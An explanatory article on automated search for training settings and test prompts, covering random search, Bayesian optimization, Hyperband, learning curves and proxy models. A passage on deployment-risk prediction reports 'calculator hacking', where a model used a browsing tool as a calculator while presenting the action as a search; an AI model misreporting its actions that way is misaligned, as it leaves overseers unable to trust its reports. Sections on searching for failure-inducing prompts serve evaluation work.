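# Searching large spaces of model configurations and prompts with surrogate models and automated screening

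## What is searched, and how a candidate is tested

In machine learning, automated search is a family of methods for finding the few useful candidates in a set too large to test in full. A program picks a candidate, tests it automatically, records the score and picks again. Developers use this process to find settings for a training run, and evaluators use it to find inputs on which a finished model fails. The statistics behind it predate machine learning. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for settings as a special case of experimental design, a field with a long tradition going back to Box and Wilson's work of 1951.

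The candidates are either configurations or prompts. A configuration sets what training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (the size of each correction to the model), the batch size (the number of examples behind each correction), the number of layers, and the mixture of training data. Testing a configuration means training a model with it and measuring the result. Franceschi and colleagues write this as $f(\lambda) = \mathcal{M}(A(\lambda))$, where the learning algorithm $A$, run with settings $\lambda$, produces a model and $\mathcal{M}$ measures how well that model does. There is usually no usable formula for $f$, so the only way to get a value is to run the test, and the same settings may give a different value next time. In their example, ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, takes more than two hours to train on a small picture collection on one rented cloud machine.

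Settings can matter as much as the type of model. Franceschi and colleagues reprint results from an experiment in which a simple logistic regression with well-chosen settings labelled 91.56% of product reviews correctly. Two convolutional neural networks labelled 91.58% and 92.22% correctly.

A prompt is the text someone gives a language model to answer. It may be an instruction that a developer wants to improve, or a test prompt that an evaluator uses to try to make the model fail. Testing a prompt means collecting the model's reply and having a judge (a second model or a classifier) decide whether the reply shows the behaviour sought. One test usually takes far less compute than a training run, so prompt searches can test many more candidates.

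### The search loop

Both searches use the same loop. The program proposes a candidate, tests it, updates its estimate of where good candidates lie, and keeps the best scorer so far, called the incumbent. When the budget runs out, the developer confirms the incumbent on test items not used to choose it. In the simplest searches, the program skips the update and proposes candidates at random.

Much of the vocabulary comes from drug discovery, where robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds. Chemists call the test an assay, and they call running it on a whole library of compounds a screen. A compound that passes is a hit and goes on to slower tests to confirm the result. Machine-learning researchers use "screen" more loosely to mean the automated test itself.

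Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues (2009), in *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation*, openly carried the method over and even used the name "petri dish" for a group of models that learned from the same video clips. They drew 7,500 random configurations of a brain-inspired vision model, 2,500 per dish, and let each model learn from its clips. They then screened the models on a quick task, telling computer-drawn cars from computer-drawn planes, with 150 test images of each. Scores ranged from chance (50%) to above 80%. They tested the top five models from each dish on four other image sets, including boats against animals and photographs of two people's faces. The selected models generally beat five published vision systems on these sets too, although their ranking changed somewhat from set to set. The run took about a week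 on 23 PlayStation 3 consoles, and the team estimated that the same work would take two years in conventional software.

That confirming step is the main evidence for the result. A top score on cars and planes could have come from luck or some quirk of the drawings, and neither would have helped with photographs of faces.

### How large the sets are

Ten settings with ten values each give $10^{10}$ configurations. At an hour per training run, one machine would need more than a million years to try them all. Real searches can have more settings, such as the 32 in a model that Bergstra and Bengio (2012) worked with in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. Trying every combination of just two values each would have taken $2^{32}$ trials, over four billion, and a single trial could take hours.

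These numbers are small compared with the number of possible prompts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a realistic vocabulary has 100,000 of them. There are therefore $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ different strings of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no user would type, so a prompt search also needs a rule for which strings to draw and how often.

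### Grid search and random search

Grid search was the standard automatic method when Bergstra and Bengio wrote. The developer lists a few values for each setting and tests every combination, so the number of trials is the product of the list lengths. A limit of $N$ trials over $d$ settings therefore allows only $N^{1/d}$ values per setting. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six settings, which allows about two values for each.

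Random search draws a new value for every setting in each trial, so 60 trials test 60 different values of each numerical setting. This helps when only a few settings matter. Suppose performance depends on the learning rate and hardly at all on a second setting. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine trials, while random search tests nine.

Bergstra and Bengio checked whether real problems have this shape. They repeated an earlier study that had tuned small neural networks on eight image-classification data sets, using grids that averaged 100 trials. Random searches over seven settings matched or beat the grids with eight trials. They fitted a statistical model to the results and found that only one to four of the seven settings had much effect on performance on any one data set. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings varied between data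 sets, so nobody could have chosen the right small grid in advance.

Random search did less well on the 32-setting model. Bergstra and Bengio compared it with experts who alternated between small grids and their own judgement, using 41 trials on average. With 128 trials, random search found a better model than the experts did on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. They attributed the experts' advantage to learning from earlier trials, which random search never does. Surrogates, statistical models that predict the score of an untested candidate, automate that kind of learning.

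The ratio of eight trials to 100 comes from small networks of that period and probably does not carry over to other problems, though the argument about wasted grid points applies wherever only a few settings matter. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still describes random search as a critical baseline for new methods, but warns that it can miss the best value of a setting that takes named options rather than numbers.

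### How many draws a search needs

How long must a random search run? Call the share of all candidates that truly have the property sought the base rate, $q$. If 50 of 1,000 configurations are good enough, $q$ is 5%. One random draw misses with probability $1-q$, and $T$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-q)^T$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^T.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving gives $T = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-q)$, which for small $q$ is close to $3/q$.

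| Base rate | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million |

Because the formula does not include the size of the set, sixty random draws have a 95% chance of including one of the best 5% of configurations whether the set holds a thousand members or $10^{10}$. But if one prompt in 100,000 triggers a failure, sixty randomly drawn prompts have a 0.06% chance of including one that does.

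A search for a good configuration differs from a search for a rare failure mainly because a best 5% of configurations always exists, whereas a failure may not. A developer is often content with a configuration in that 5%. Franceschi and colleagues describe the practical aim as finding "reasonably good" configurations quickly, rather than the true optimum. Being in the top 5% does not guarantee quality, however, and Pinto and colleagues put their really strong models at about one in 500. An evaluator looking for a dangerous reply does not know the base rate, which may be zero, and a prompt that ranks in the top 5% for riskiness may still get a harmless answer. If $N$ random draws turn up no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about $3/N$.

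Even very rare failures matter in deployment because models handle so many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle each day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*: at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average. Testing on large samples of realistic conversations helps, but it can still miss very rare failures. OpenAI replays past user conversations with an unreleased model and counts the bad replies. The company says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that this method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once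 in ten million conversations has under a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million conversations.

A behaviour can also be rare among the replies to a single prompt. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply now and a harmful one later. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of producing the behaviour its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most predictable reply, the judge found harm for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled replies to each request, the judge had found at least one harmful reply for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

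A base rate is meaningful only if the rule for drawing prompts is stated. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built several explicit rules for generating prompts and estimated how often 12 models responded with severe over-generation, meaning extremely long replies. The estimates changed substantially with the rule as well as with the model. Eshra and colleagues also point out that searches steered towards failures find more of them, but the share of failures among the prompts tried no longer estimates how often failures occur under the original rule.

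### When a hit is real

Even if the draw formula ensures that the sample contains a good candidate, the test may not recognize it. Suppose an evaluator tries 10,000 prompts, of which 20 actually make a model reveal a password, a base rate of 0.2%. A judge flags 118 replies. Of these, 18 are real leaks (true positives) and 100 are harmless replies flagged by mistake (false positives). The judge misses the other two leaks. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 of 118, or 15%. The judge wrongly flags only about 1% of harmless replies, but most of its flags are still false because harmless replies are so much more common than leaks.

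If a developer scores 50 instructions on the same 200 questions and keeps the best, those 200 questions are the selection set. Another 500 questions that the developer uses only after choosing are a held-out set, but they stop being held out as soon as their scores influence the choice. For one of their collections of handwritten digits, Bergstra and Bengio had 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing among configurations and 50,000 for the final measurement.

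### Three sources of error

A measured score can mislead for three separate reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Test scores are noisy because the number of test items is finite and because chance affects both training and the model's replies. A model that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points on 200 items and 0.7 on 2,000, so two configurations that differ by one point are hard to tell apart on the smaller set. Bergstra and Bengio warn that with a small selection set, uncertainty about which candidate is best can exceed the uncertainty about any one candidate's final score. More items reduce the noise, but picking the top score out of many adds an upward bias, known as the winner's curse.

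Testing more items does not correct a judge's misclassifications. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, "harmful" meant a judge score of at least 0.75 on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for about 63% of the requests. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge did better than that, at least on this model's replies. If its errors were spread evenly across requests, its false-positive rate cannot have been much above one in 50,000. Such errors can be addressed by checking the judge against careful human labels or by replacing it.

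The remaining error is a test that measures the wrong quantity. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the research paper on OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using a web-browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2. They fixed the prediction before looking at the measurements from real use, although it included an update to their method made after the model's release. The same judge graded the simulated and real conversations, so a change of judge cannot explain the gap. The team then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, compared the results with the model's behavior in real use, and traced most of the error to differences between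 the simulated environment and the real one. A larger simulation would have made the estimate more precise without removing this error.

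## Surrogate models that choose the next configuration

Unlike random search, a search with a surrogate uses the results of finished trials to choose the next configuration. It can pick one with a high predicted score or one whose predicted score is still uncertain. A prediction usually takes seconds and a training run can take hours, so even a rough surrogate may save a lot of computation. The method is called Bayesian optimization when the surrogate gives a probability distribution for each score rather than a single number.

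### One round of Bayesian optimization

The search begins with runs spread evenly over the allowed range of each setting. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used five initial runs per setting, so a problem with ten settings starts with 50 runs.

The program then fits the surrogate to those scores. The standard choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all configurations as one joint normal distribution in which similar configurations have similar scores. A function called the kernel defines what counts as similar. A common kernel for two configurations $x$ and $x'$ is

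$$k(x,x') = s^2\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\frac{x_i-x'_i}{\ell_i}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $s^2$ is the overall variance of the scores, and the length-scale $\ell_i$ sets how far apart two values of setting $i$ can be before their scores are only weakly correlated. If $\ell$ for the learning rate is a factor of ten, the scores at two rates a factor of ten apart have a correlation of 0.61, and the scores at two rates a factor of 100 apart have a correlation of 0.14. A setting that hardly affects the score gets a very long length-scale, so the surrogate can capture the pattern that Bergstra and Bengio found, in which a few settings account for most of the variation in scores.

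Suppose $n$ runs have produced the scores $y$. Let $m$ be the score expected before any run, $K$ the $n \times n$ table of kernel values between tested configurations, $k(x)$ the list of kernel values between a new configuration $x$ and the tested ones, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise in a single score. The predicted mean and variance for $x$ are

$$\mu(x) = m + k(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y-m),$$

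$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k(x).$$

The mean starts at $m$ and moves up or down according to how nearby runs did. The variance starts at its full value and shrinks near tested configurations. The variance formula does not include the observed scores $y$, as *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) also notes, so for a fixed kernel, how well the runs went does not affect the uncertainty.

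For example, suppose the surrogate initially expects an accuracy of 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. A run at some learning rate then scores 80%. For a rate ten times higher, the surrogate now predicts 77.9% with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. For a rate 100 times higher, it predicts 75.7% with a standard deviation of almost 5 points, nearly the same as its prediction before the run.

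An acquisition function combines each configuration's predicted mean and variance into a single number, and the program trains the configuration with the highest number. It then adds the new score to $y$, refits the surrogate and repeats. Johnson and colleagues allowed up to 30 such rounds after the starting points, and stopped early if ten rounds in a row brought no improvement.

### Expected improvement

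The acquisition function in their experiments was expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the incumbent, counting a worse result as zero. With $f^*$ for the incumbent's score, it is

$$\mathrm{EI} = (\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. A high predicted mean increases the first term, and uncertainty increases the second.

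Say the incumbent has a score of 0.80. Candidate A has a predicted mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so $z=1$ and

$$\mathrm{EI}_A = 0.01 \times 0.841 + 0.01 \times 0.242 = 0.0108.$$

Candidate B has a predicted mean of 0.79, below the incumbent, but a standard deviation of 0.04. That gives $z=-0.25$ and

$$\mathrm{EI}_B = -0.01 \times 0.401 + 0.04 \times 0.387 = 0.0115.$$

The program trains B first because B may beat the incumbent by several points, although its chance of beating it at all is only 40%, against 84% for A. A rule that maximized the probability of improvement would train A first.

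B ranks only slightly ahead of A. If the surrogate's standard deviation for B were 0.038 instead of 0.04, B's expected improvement would be 0.0107 and A would be tried first. The order of the trials therefore depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimates as well as on the predicted means.

The formula also treats the incumbent's score of 0.80 as exact, though luck may have raised it. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) adapts the formula to noisy scores, using a Gaussian process in which each run has its own noise variance. This suits a search where developers score some configurations on 200 test items and others on 2,000.

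### When the noise term is wrong

Developers rarely know the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ in advance. They usually estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the noise variance and kernel settings that make the observed scores most probable. After a dozen runs, several different settings may fit the scores well. If two neighbouring configurations score differently, performance may change quickly between them, or one run may have been lucky.

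If the assumed noise is zero, the surrogate predicts exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, for the configuration that scored 80% in its single run. The expected improvement from a repeat run is then zero, so the program never checks the score, and if the score was a fluke, the program keeps trying similar configurations because of it. With an assumed noise of 5 points, the prediction drops to 77.5%, give or take 3.5 points, which removes half of the apparent gain. If the assumed noise is larger still, all the predictions move closer to the average, and the search becomes little better than random.

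On Borehole, a standard engineering test function, Johnson and colleagues found that Gaussian processes fitted with the default settings of GPyTorch, a widely used software package, often predicted little more than the average of the data. They explain that the likelihood has many local peaks, and that a fit that stops at a poor one can badly distort the noise term. Their own package, GP+, which starts the fit from 16 points, avoided the problem on Borehole. *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (2014) had already warned that estimating kernel settings from very few runs often fails badly.

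Underestimating the noise also makes the surrogate overconfident. In a simulation in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020), the true noise was four times the assumed noise, and the confidence bounds were wrong after 10 observations and again after 20. The bounds were designed to withstand a badly chosen kernel, but that did not protect them against a wrong noise level.

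Repeating runs is the most direct way to estimate noise. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a guide for automated chemistry, recommends setting the noise variance from replicate measurements and says a rough value is enough. In model training, a replicate is a run of the same configuration with a different random seed. The guide also warns that noise can differ between experimental conditions. This is probably true of training too, since runs near the highest workable learning rate tend to be less stable. Replicates of one stable configuration would then understate the noise in less stable ones.

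A high likelihood does not guarantee a good fit. In regression tests by Johnson and colleagues, the model with the highest likelihood on the training data was also the best, or nearly the best, on new data. But the ordering of models by likelihood held on new data in only one of their four classification problems.

### Tree-structured Parzen estimators and random forests

Gaussian processes work best with a modest number of runs and with numerical settings whose effects are smooth. But many searches include settings that take named options, such as the type of optimizer, or settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) gives the example of a network with two or three layers, each with its own dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). A two-layer network has no third dropout rate, so it is unclear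 how similar it is to a three-layer network.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, avoids the question by turning the prediction round. It does not predict a score from a configuration. It splits the finished runs into good and poor ones and estimates how each group is distributed over the settings. As Franceschi and colleagues describe it, a threshold separates, for instance, the best 15% of runs from the rest. One density, $l$, describes the good runs, and another, $g$, describes the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a new configuration $\lambda$ lands in the good group is

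$$\frac{\gamma\, l(\lambda)}{\gamma\, l(\lambda)+(1-\gamma)\,g(\lambda)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of runs in the good group. The program picks candidates for which $l/g$ is high.

Suppose 40 runs have finished and the best six count as good. Three of the six used learning rates in a narrow middle band, and so did three of the other 34, so a new run in that band has a 3 in 6 chance of being good. A higher band contains one good run and eleven poor ones, so the chance there is 1 in 12. The real method uses smooth curves instead of bands, but the calculation is the same.

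The original work on TPE presented the rule as expected improvement, but *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* points out that in this model it is equivalent to probability of improvement. The rule measures how likely a candidate is to pass the threshold, regardless of how far it passes it.

TPE can handle settings that exist only under certain conditions. *Auto-WEKA* (2012) describes how TPE arranges the settings in a tree, starts at the root and follows only the branches that apply to the current candidate. Each setting has its own one-dimensional density. The drawback is that TPE assumes settings are independent if they never share a path from root to leaf. If large batches need high learning rates and small batches need low ones, and the two settings sit on separate branches, TPE's densities can show that large batches and low learning rates both occur among good runs, but not that they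 do badly together.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts configurations through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average score of the runs that end up in the same leaf. The forest averages the trees' predictions and uses the spread of those predictions to measure uncertainty. SMAC, a long-established search program, uses forests this way. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) follows the SMAC convention of requiring at least three runs in a leaf, so that a tree cannot base a rule on one lucky result early in the search.

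Forests accept named options and conditional settings directly, and they stay fast to fit as runs accumulate. According to *mlr3mbo* (2026), which describes a Bayesian optimization package, the time to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, while the time to fit a forest grows only a little faster than linearly. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 therefore makes fitting take about 1,000 times as long for the Gaussian process and about 15 times as long for the forest. The difference rarely matters when each run is a long training job, because few developers can afford 1,000 of them.

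*Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) recommends forests as a baseline that needs little compute and copes well with outliers and sudden jumps in the scores, but says their uncertainty estimates are more coarsely calibrated. A tree predicts a constant value within each leaf, so its prediction stays flat beyond the range of learning rates tested. With little data, *mlr3mbo* favors the Gaussian process for its uncertainty estimates and smoother extrapolation. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, suggests TPE when performance has several separate peaks or abrupt changes, or when the noise is not Gaussian.

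### How the surrogates compare in tests

Recent comparisons mostly favour the Gaussian process, at least on problems with few runs. Johnson and colleagues tested their Gaussian process against TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of artificial data tables. TabPFN takes the finished runs as input and predicts results for new configurations without fitting, so it avoids the trouble with maximum likelihood.

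They ran ten independent searches per problem, with five starting points per setting and up to 30 further evaluations guided by expected improvement. The Gaussian process did better on every problem except the Zakharov function. Scores on that function cover an enormous range, which the standard rescaling in their Gaussian process package handled poorly. The results were similar at low and high noise.

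The margin is hard to interpret for two reasons. The Gaussian process could search for the highest expected improvement by following gradients from 64 starting points, whereas TabPFN had to choose from a list of 5,000 candidates, which may account for some of its deficit. The team also wrote the winning Gaussian process package. *BOCoDe* (2026), a collection of engineering problems for testing such methods, removes the unequal search by comparing surrogates under the same acquisition function and optimizer. The Gaussian process was statistically tied for best under all three acquisition methods, TabPFN ranked below it each time, and the random forest was consistently worst. TabICL, another pre-trained network for data tables, tied with the Gaussian process under two of the three.

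Both comparisons used test functions or engineering problems, where an evaluation does not involve training a network. They provide little evidence about searches with many conditional settings, where forests and TPE should have an advantage. Named options alone may not rule out a Gaussian process, which found good designs faster than TabPFN on some problems, including a column-buckling problem with named options.

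### Successive halving and Hyperband

So far every trial has been a complete training run. But many bad configurations perform badly early in training, and stopping them then leaves more budget for others. Successive halving does this without a surrogate. It trains every configuration briefly, ranks them, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer, repeating until one is left. The original version drops half at each stage, or rung. The reduction factor is now often 3, which keeps the best third.

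Take 81 configurations, a reduction factor of 3 and a maximum of 81 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The rungs are:

- 81 configurations for 1 epoch each
- 27 configurations for 3 epochs each
- 9 configurations for 9 epochs each
- 3 configurations for 27 epochs each
- 1 configuration for 81 epochs

Each rung takes 81 epochs, so the total is 405 if every rung restarts training from scratch. Training all 81 configurations in full would take $81 \times 81 = 6{,}561$ epochs, about 16 times as many. If the program saves partly trained models and resumes them, the total falls to 297.

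The right time for the first cut depends on how soon good configurations pull ahead. One epoch is plenty if they do so at once and far too little if they start slowly. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes this difficulty with bands around each learning curve, the plot of a configuration's loss during training. The band shows how far the loss at a given point can be from its final value. Two configurations are safe to rank once this distance, for both, is no more than half the gap between their final losses, but nobody knows the bands or the gap beforehand.

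Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times with different starting points. Li and colleagues give these runs, which they call brackets, for a maximum of 81 epochs:

| Configurations at the start | Epochs before the first cut | Configurations at each rung | Total epochs, restarting each rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81, 27, 9, 3, 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 324 |
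| 9 | 9 | 9, 3, 1 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 6, 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | 5 | 405 |

The bottom row is random search, with every configuration trained in full. The general formula in the same paper gives slightly larger starting groups of 34, 15 and 8 in the three middle brackets, so those brackets come closer to the intended budget. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* uses that formula, with a nominal budget of 405 per bracket.

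Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with SMAC, TPE and random search on three image-classification sets. They ran each search ten times, each time with a budget equal to 50 complete training runs. On CIFAR-10, Hyperband was more than ten times as fast as its competitors. On a set of rotated digits, it was more than ten times as fast as the ordinary surrogate methods and five times as fast as a version of SMAC that stopped unpromising runs early. That version of SMAC beat Hyperband on the third set, photographs of house numbers. The networks were small even for their time, so the speed-ups are not a forecast for current models. The house-number result suggests that early stopping and a surrogate can work well together.

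Hyperband draws its configurations at random. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search, notes that Hyperband can fall behind Bayesian optimization in longer searches because it doesn't learn from earlier configurations. Li and colleagues point out that Hyperband could use any other sampling method instead.

### When learning curves cross

Early stopping fails when the eventual winner starts slowly. Consider two invented configurations, one with a high learning rate and one with a low learning rate, and their accuracy in per cent:

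| Epochs | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 64.4 |
| 9 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| 27 | 74.4 | 77.5 |
| 81 | 74.8 | 80.2 |

The curves cross shortly after the tenth epoch. In the bracket of 81, a configuration must be among the best 27 after one epoch to continue. If the cutoff is 55%, the program drops the configuration with the low learning rate, which would have finished more than five points ahead. A larger test set would not help, because the score after one epoch was accurate but predicted the score after 81 epochs poorly.

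Hyperband's later brackets partly protect against dropping a good configuration too early. One bracket trains six configurations for 27 epochs before any cut, which would be long enough for a good one with a low learning rate to score well. But each bracket draws new configurations, so Hyperband does not recover the one it dropped, and with far fewer draws it is less likely to find a similar one.

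Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured how much crossing learning curves hurt successive halving. They collected curves for a large range of standard classifiers on 265 data sets, 72 of them from a more carefully selected benchmark. Each curve shows error against the number of training examples, not epochs, averaged over 25 repeats with different splits of the data. They then ran successive halving on five classifiers whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. It nearly always chose the best or second-best classifier in the first group. It did so less often in the second, and the final error of its choice was further from the best available.

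On the selected benchmark, 14.3% of curves were badly shaped, meaning they departed significantly from the expected pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. The test for this would flag at most 5% of curves by chance. In 7.1% of curves, the error rose with more data and did not recover. The share of badly shaped curves ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58.1% for one version of the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. For a simple neural network it was 27.9%, but standardizing the input data removed most of the problem. All the classifiers ran with default settings on tabular data, so these percentages do not apply to training large language models.

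### Predicting the rest of a curve

If the program could predict where each curve will end, it would not need to judge a configuration by its current score. A common approach fits a formula such as

$$\text{score}(t)=a-b\,t^{-c},$$

where $t$ is the number of epochs and $a$ is the level at which the curve flattens out. For the low learning rate in the table, the scores at 1, 3 and 9 epochs give $a=84\%$ and a predicted score of 80.2% at 81 epochs. The program would keep the configuration even though it was behind at all three points.

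That only works with exact scores. If noise lowers the measurement at 9 epochs from 72.7% to 70.7%, the same calculation gives 75.6% for $a$ and 74.7% for the score at 81 epochs, so the configuration would look slightly worse than its rival. Yan and colleagues found that typical fitting errors were more than ten times as large for curves that do not improve steadily as for those that do. They also cite earlier work in which fitted formulas often did no better than picking the configuration with the best latest score.

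Combining information from many configurations makes the predictions less fragile. Freeze–thaw Bayesian optimization (2014) uses a surrogate to model whole learning curves. After each short stretch of training, the program predicts how every paused run would continue, then resumes the most promising one or starts a new one. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds three Gaussian surrogates of this sort. All three share information between configurations about the final level of the curves, but they differ in whether they also share information about the path towards it.

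A developer can also use the same predictions to decide when to end the whole search. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* sets a penalty $\lambda$ for each stretch of training and maximizes the best score found minus the total penalty. Its stopping rule, based on expected improvement, does at least as well on average as stopping immediately. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rule can therefore continue for at most $1/\lambda$ further stretches on average, since the penalty for more would exceed any possible gain.

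*Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) lets the developer choose how to penalize the search for using more of its training budget. After $b$ epochs of a total budget $B$, the value of the search is the best score so far minus $\alpha(b/B)^c$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $c=1$, a best score of 0.80 after a tenth of the budget gives a value of 0.79. Continuing to half the budget increases the value only if the best score rises above 0.84. A larger $c$ makes early epochs add less to the penalty and late epochs add more.

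### Measuring part of a fixed library

Some searches require a result for every candidate on a finite list. A drug company may want to know which compounds in its library affect a certain cell, or an evaluator may have a fixed file of test prompts. They can measure some of the candidates, train a model on the results and predict the rest.

Neporozhnii, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Biological Data Acquisition Through Inference Set Design*, propose measuring the candidates that are hardest to predict. In each round the program trains a classifier on the results so far and sends the items with the least confident predictions to the laboratory. Accuracy over the whole library is

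$$\frac{\text{items measured}+\text{items predicted correctly}}{\text{all items}},$$

with every measured item counting as correct. Measuring a difficult item therefore removes a likely error from the predicted part, even if the classifier learns nothing general from it.

The stopping rule uses the same order. If less confident predictions are also less often right, accuracy on the batch just measured should be no higher than accuracy on the remaining items. Suppose the classifier was right on 95% of a batch of 1,000. Under the paper's bound, its accuracy on the rest is at least 93.1%, with 95% confidence. With half the library measured, total accuracy is at least $0.5+0.5\times0.931$, or 96.6%, so a laboratory that accepts 96% accuracy can stop.

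The team compared this method with random selection, using three random seeds each time. On QM9, a set of 134,000 small molecules, the task was to predict whether a certain energy gap was above or below the median. After 30% of the molecules had been measured, choosing by confidence brought accuracy on the rest close to 100%, well ahead of random selection. But classifiers trained on the two selections did about equally well on separate test molecules. The gain came from measuring the hard molecules, which left easier ones to predict. To confirm this, the team listed 4,944 molecules that at least four of five separately trained models got wrong, and found that the confidence-based method measured them much sooner than random selection did.

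The savings on real laboratory data were smaller. On a public set of 1,674 compounds and 151 genes, the method did only slightly better than random choice, perhaps because there were too few compounds to learn from. On a company's private set of about 103,000 compounds, it reached the target of 98% accuracy after measuring around 80% of the library, though nobody outside the company can check that result. Measuring 80% guarantees 80% accuracy, so the classifier had to be right on nine in ten of the remaining compounds, and the laboratory would save a fifth of its experiments.

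Using the method on test prompts would raise two problems. The method assumes that every measured label is correct, which Neporozhnii and colleagues call an important limitation, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, and the judge may mislabel the answer. Overall accuracy is also the wrong target for rare failures. In a library where 0.2% of prompts cause a failure, predicting "no failure" for every prompt is 99.8% accurate without any measurements, so the program could stop immediately and miss every failure. An evaluator would need a target such as the share of failures found, which the stopping rule does not cover.

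## Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Successive halving saves compute by cutting full-size runs short. For the largest language models, even that can take too much compute, since there may be only enough for one full-size run. Developers therefore test candidates on proxy models, which are smaller or train for less time, and expect the candidate that does best there to do best at full size too. Many published checks of this expectation look at choices about training data, such as which collection of text to use or how much of each kind to include.

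### Choosing a data mixture

A data mixture gives a share $p_j$ to each of $m$ domains, which are groups of text such as sports pages or Python code. The shares add up to 1, and a run on $R$ tokens takes $p_jR$ of them from domain $j$. Even if every share must be a multiple of 10%, 24 domains allow about 93 million mixtures.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, examined a common way of choosing among them, which they needed for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. It has four steps:

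1. Draw $K$ mixtures at random and train a small proxy model on each.
2. Score every proxy on the tasks that matter, and fit a regression that predicts the scores from the mixture.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted score.
4. Train the large model once, on that mixture.

The regression is a surrogate, but the procedure needs no acquisition function because the developer draws all the mixtures in advance. This also lets the proxies train in parallel.

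Chen and colleagues score models in bits per byte, which is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. For each task $i$ they fit the log-linear form

$$\hat f_i(p)=c_i+e^{A_{i1}p_1+A_{i2}p_2+\cdots+A_{im}p_m}.$$

No mixture can bring the loss on task $i$ below the positive constant $c_i$. A negative $A_{ij}$ means that more text from domain $j$ lowers the loss on task $i$.

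An invented example with two domains, web text and code, shows how the method works. Let $x$ be the share of code, and suppose the proxies yield these two fits:

$$\hat f_{\text{questions}}=0.5+e^{-1.2(1-x)+0.2x},\qquad \hat f_{\text{programming}}=0.4+e^{-3x}.$$

| Share of code | Loss on questions | Loss on programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
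| 45% | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

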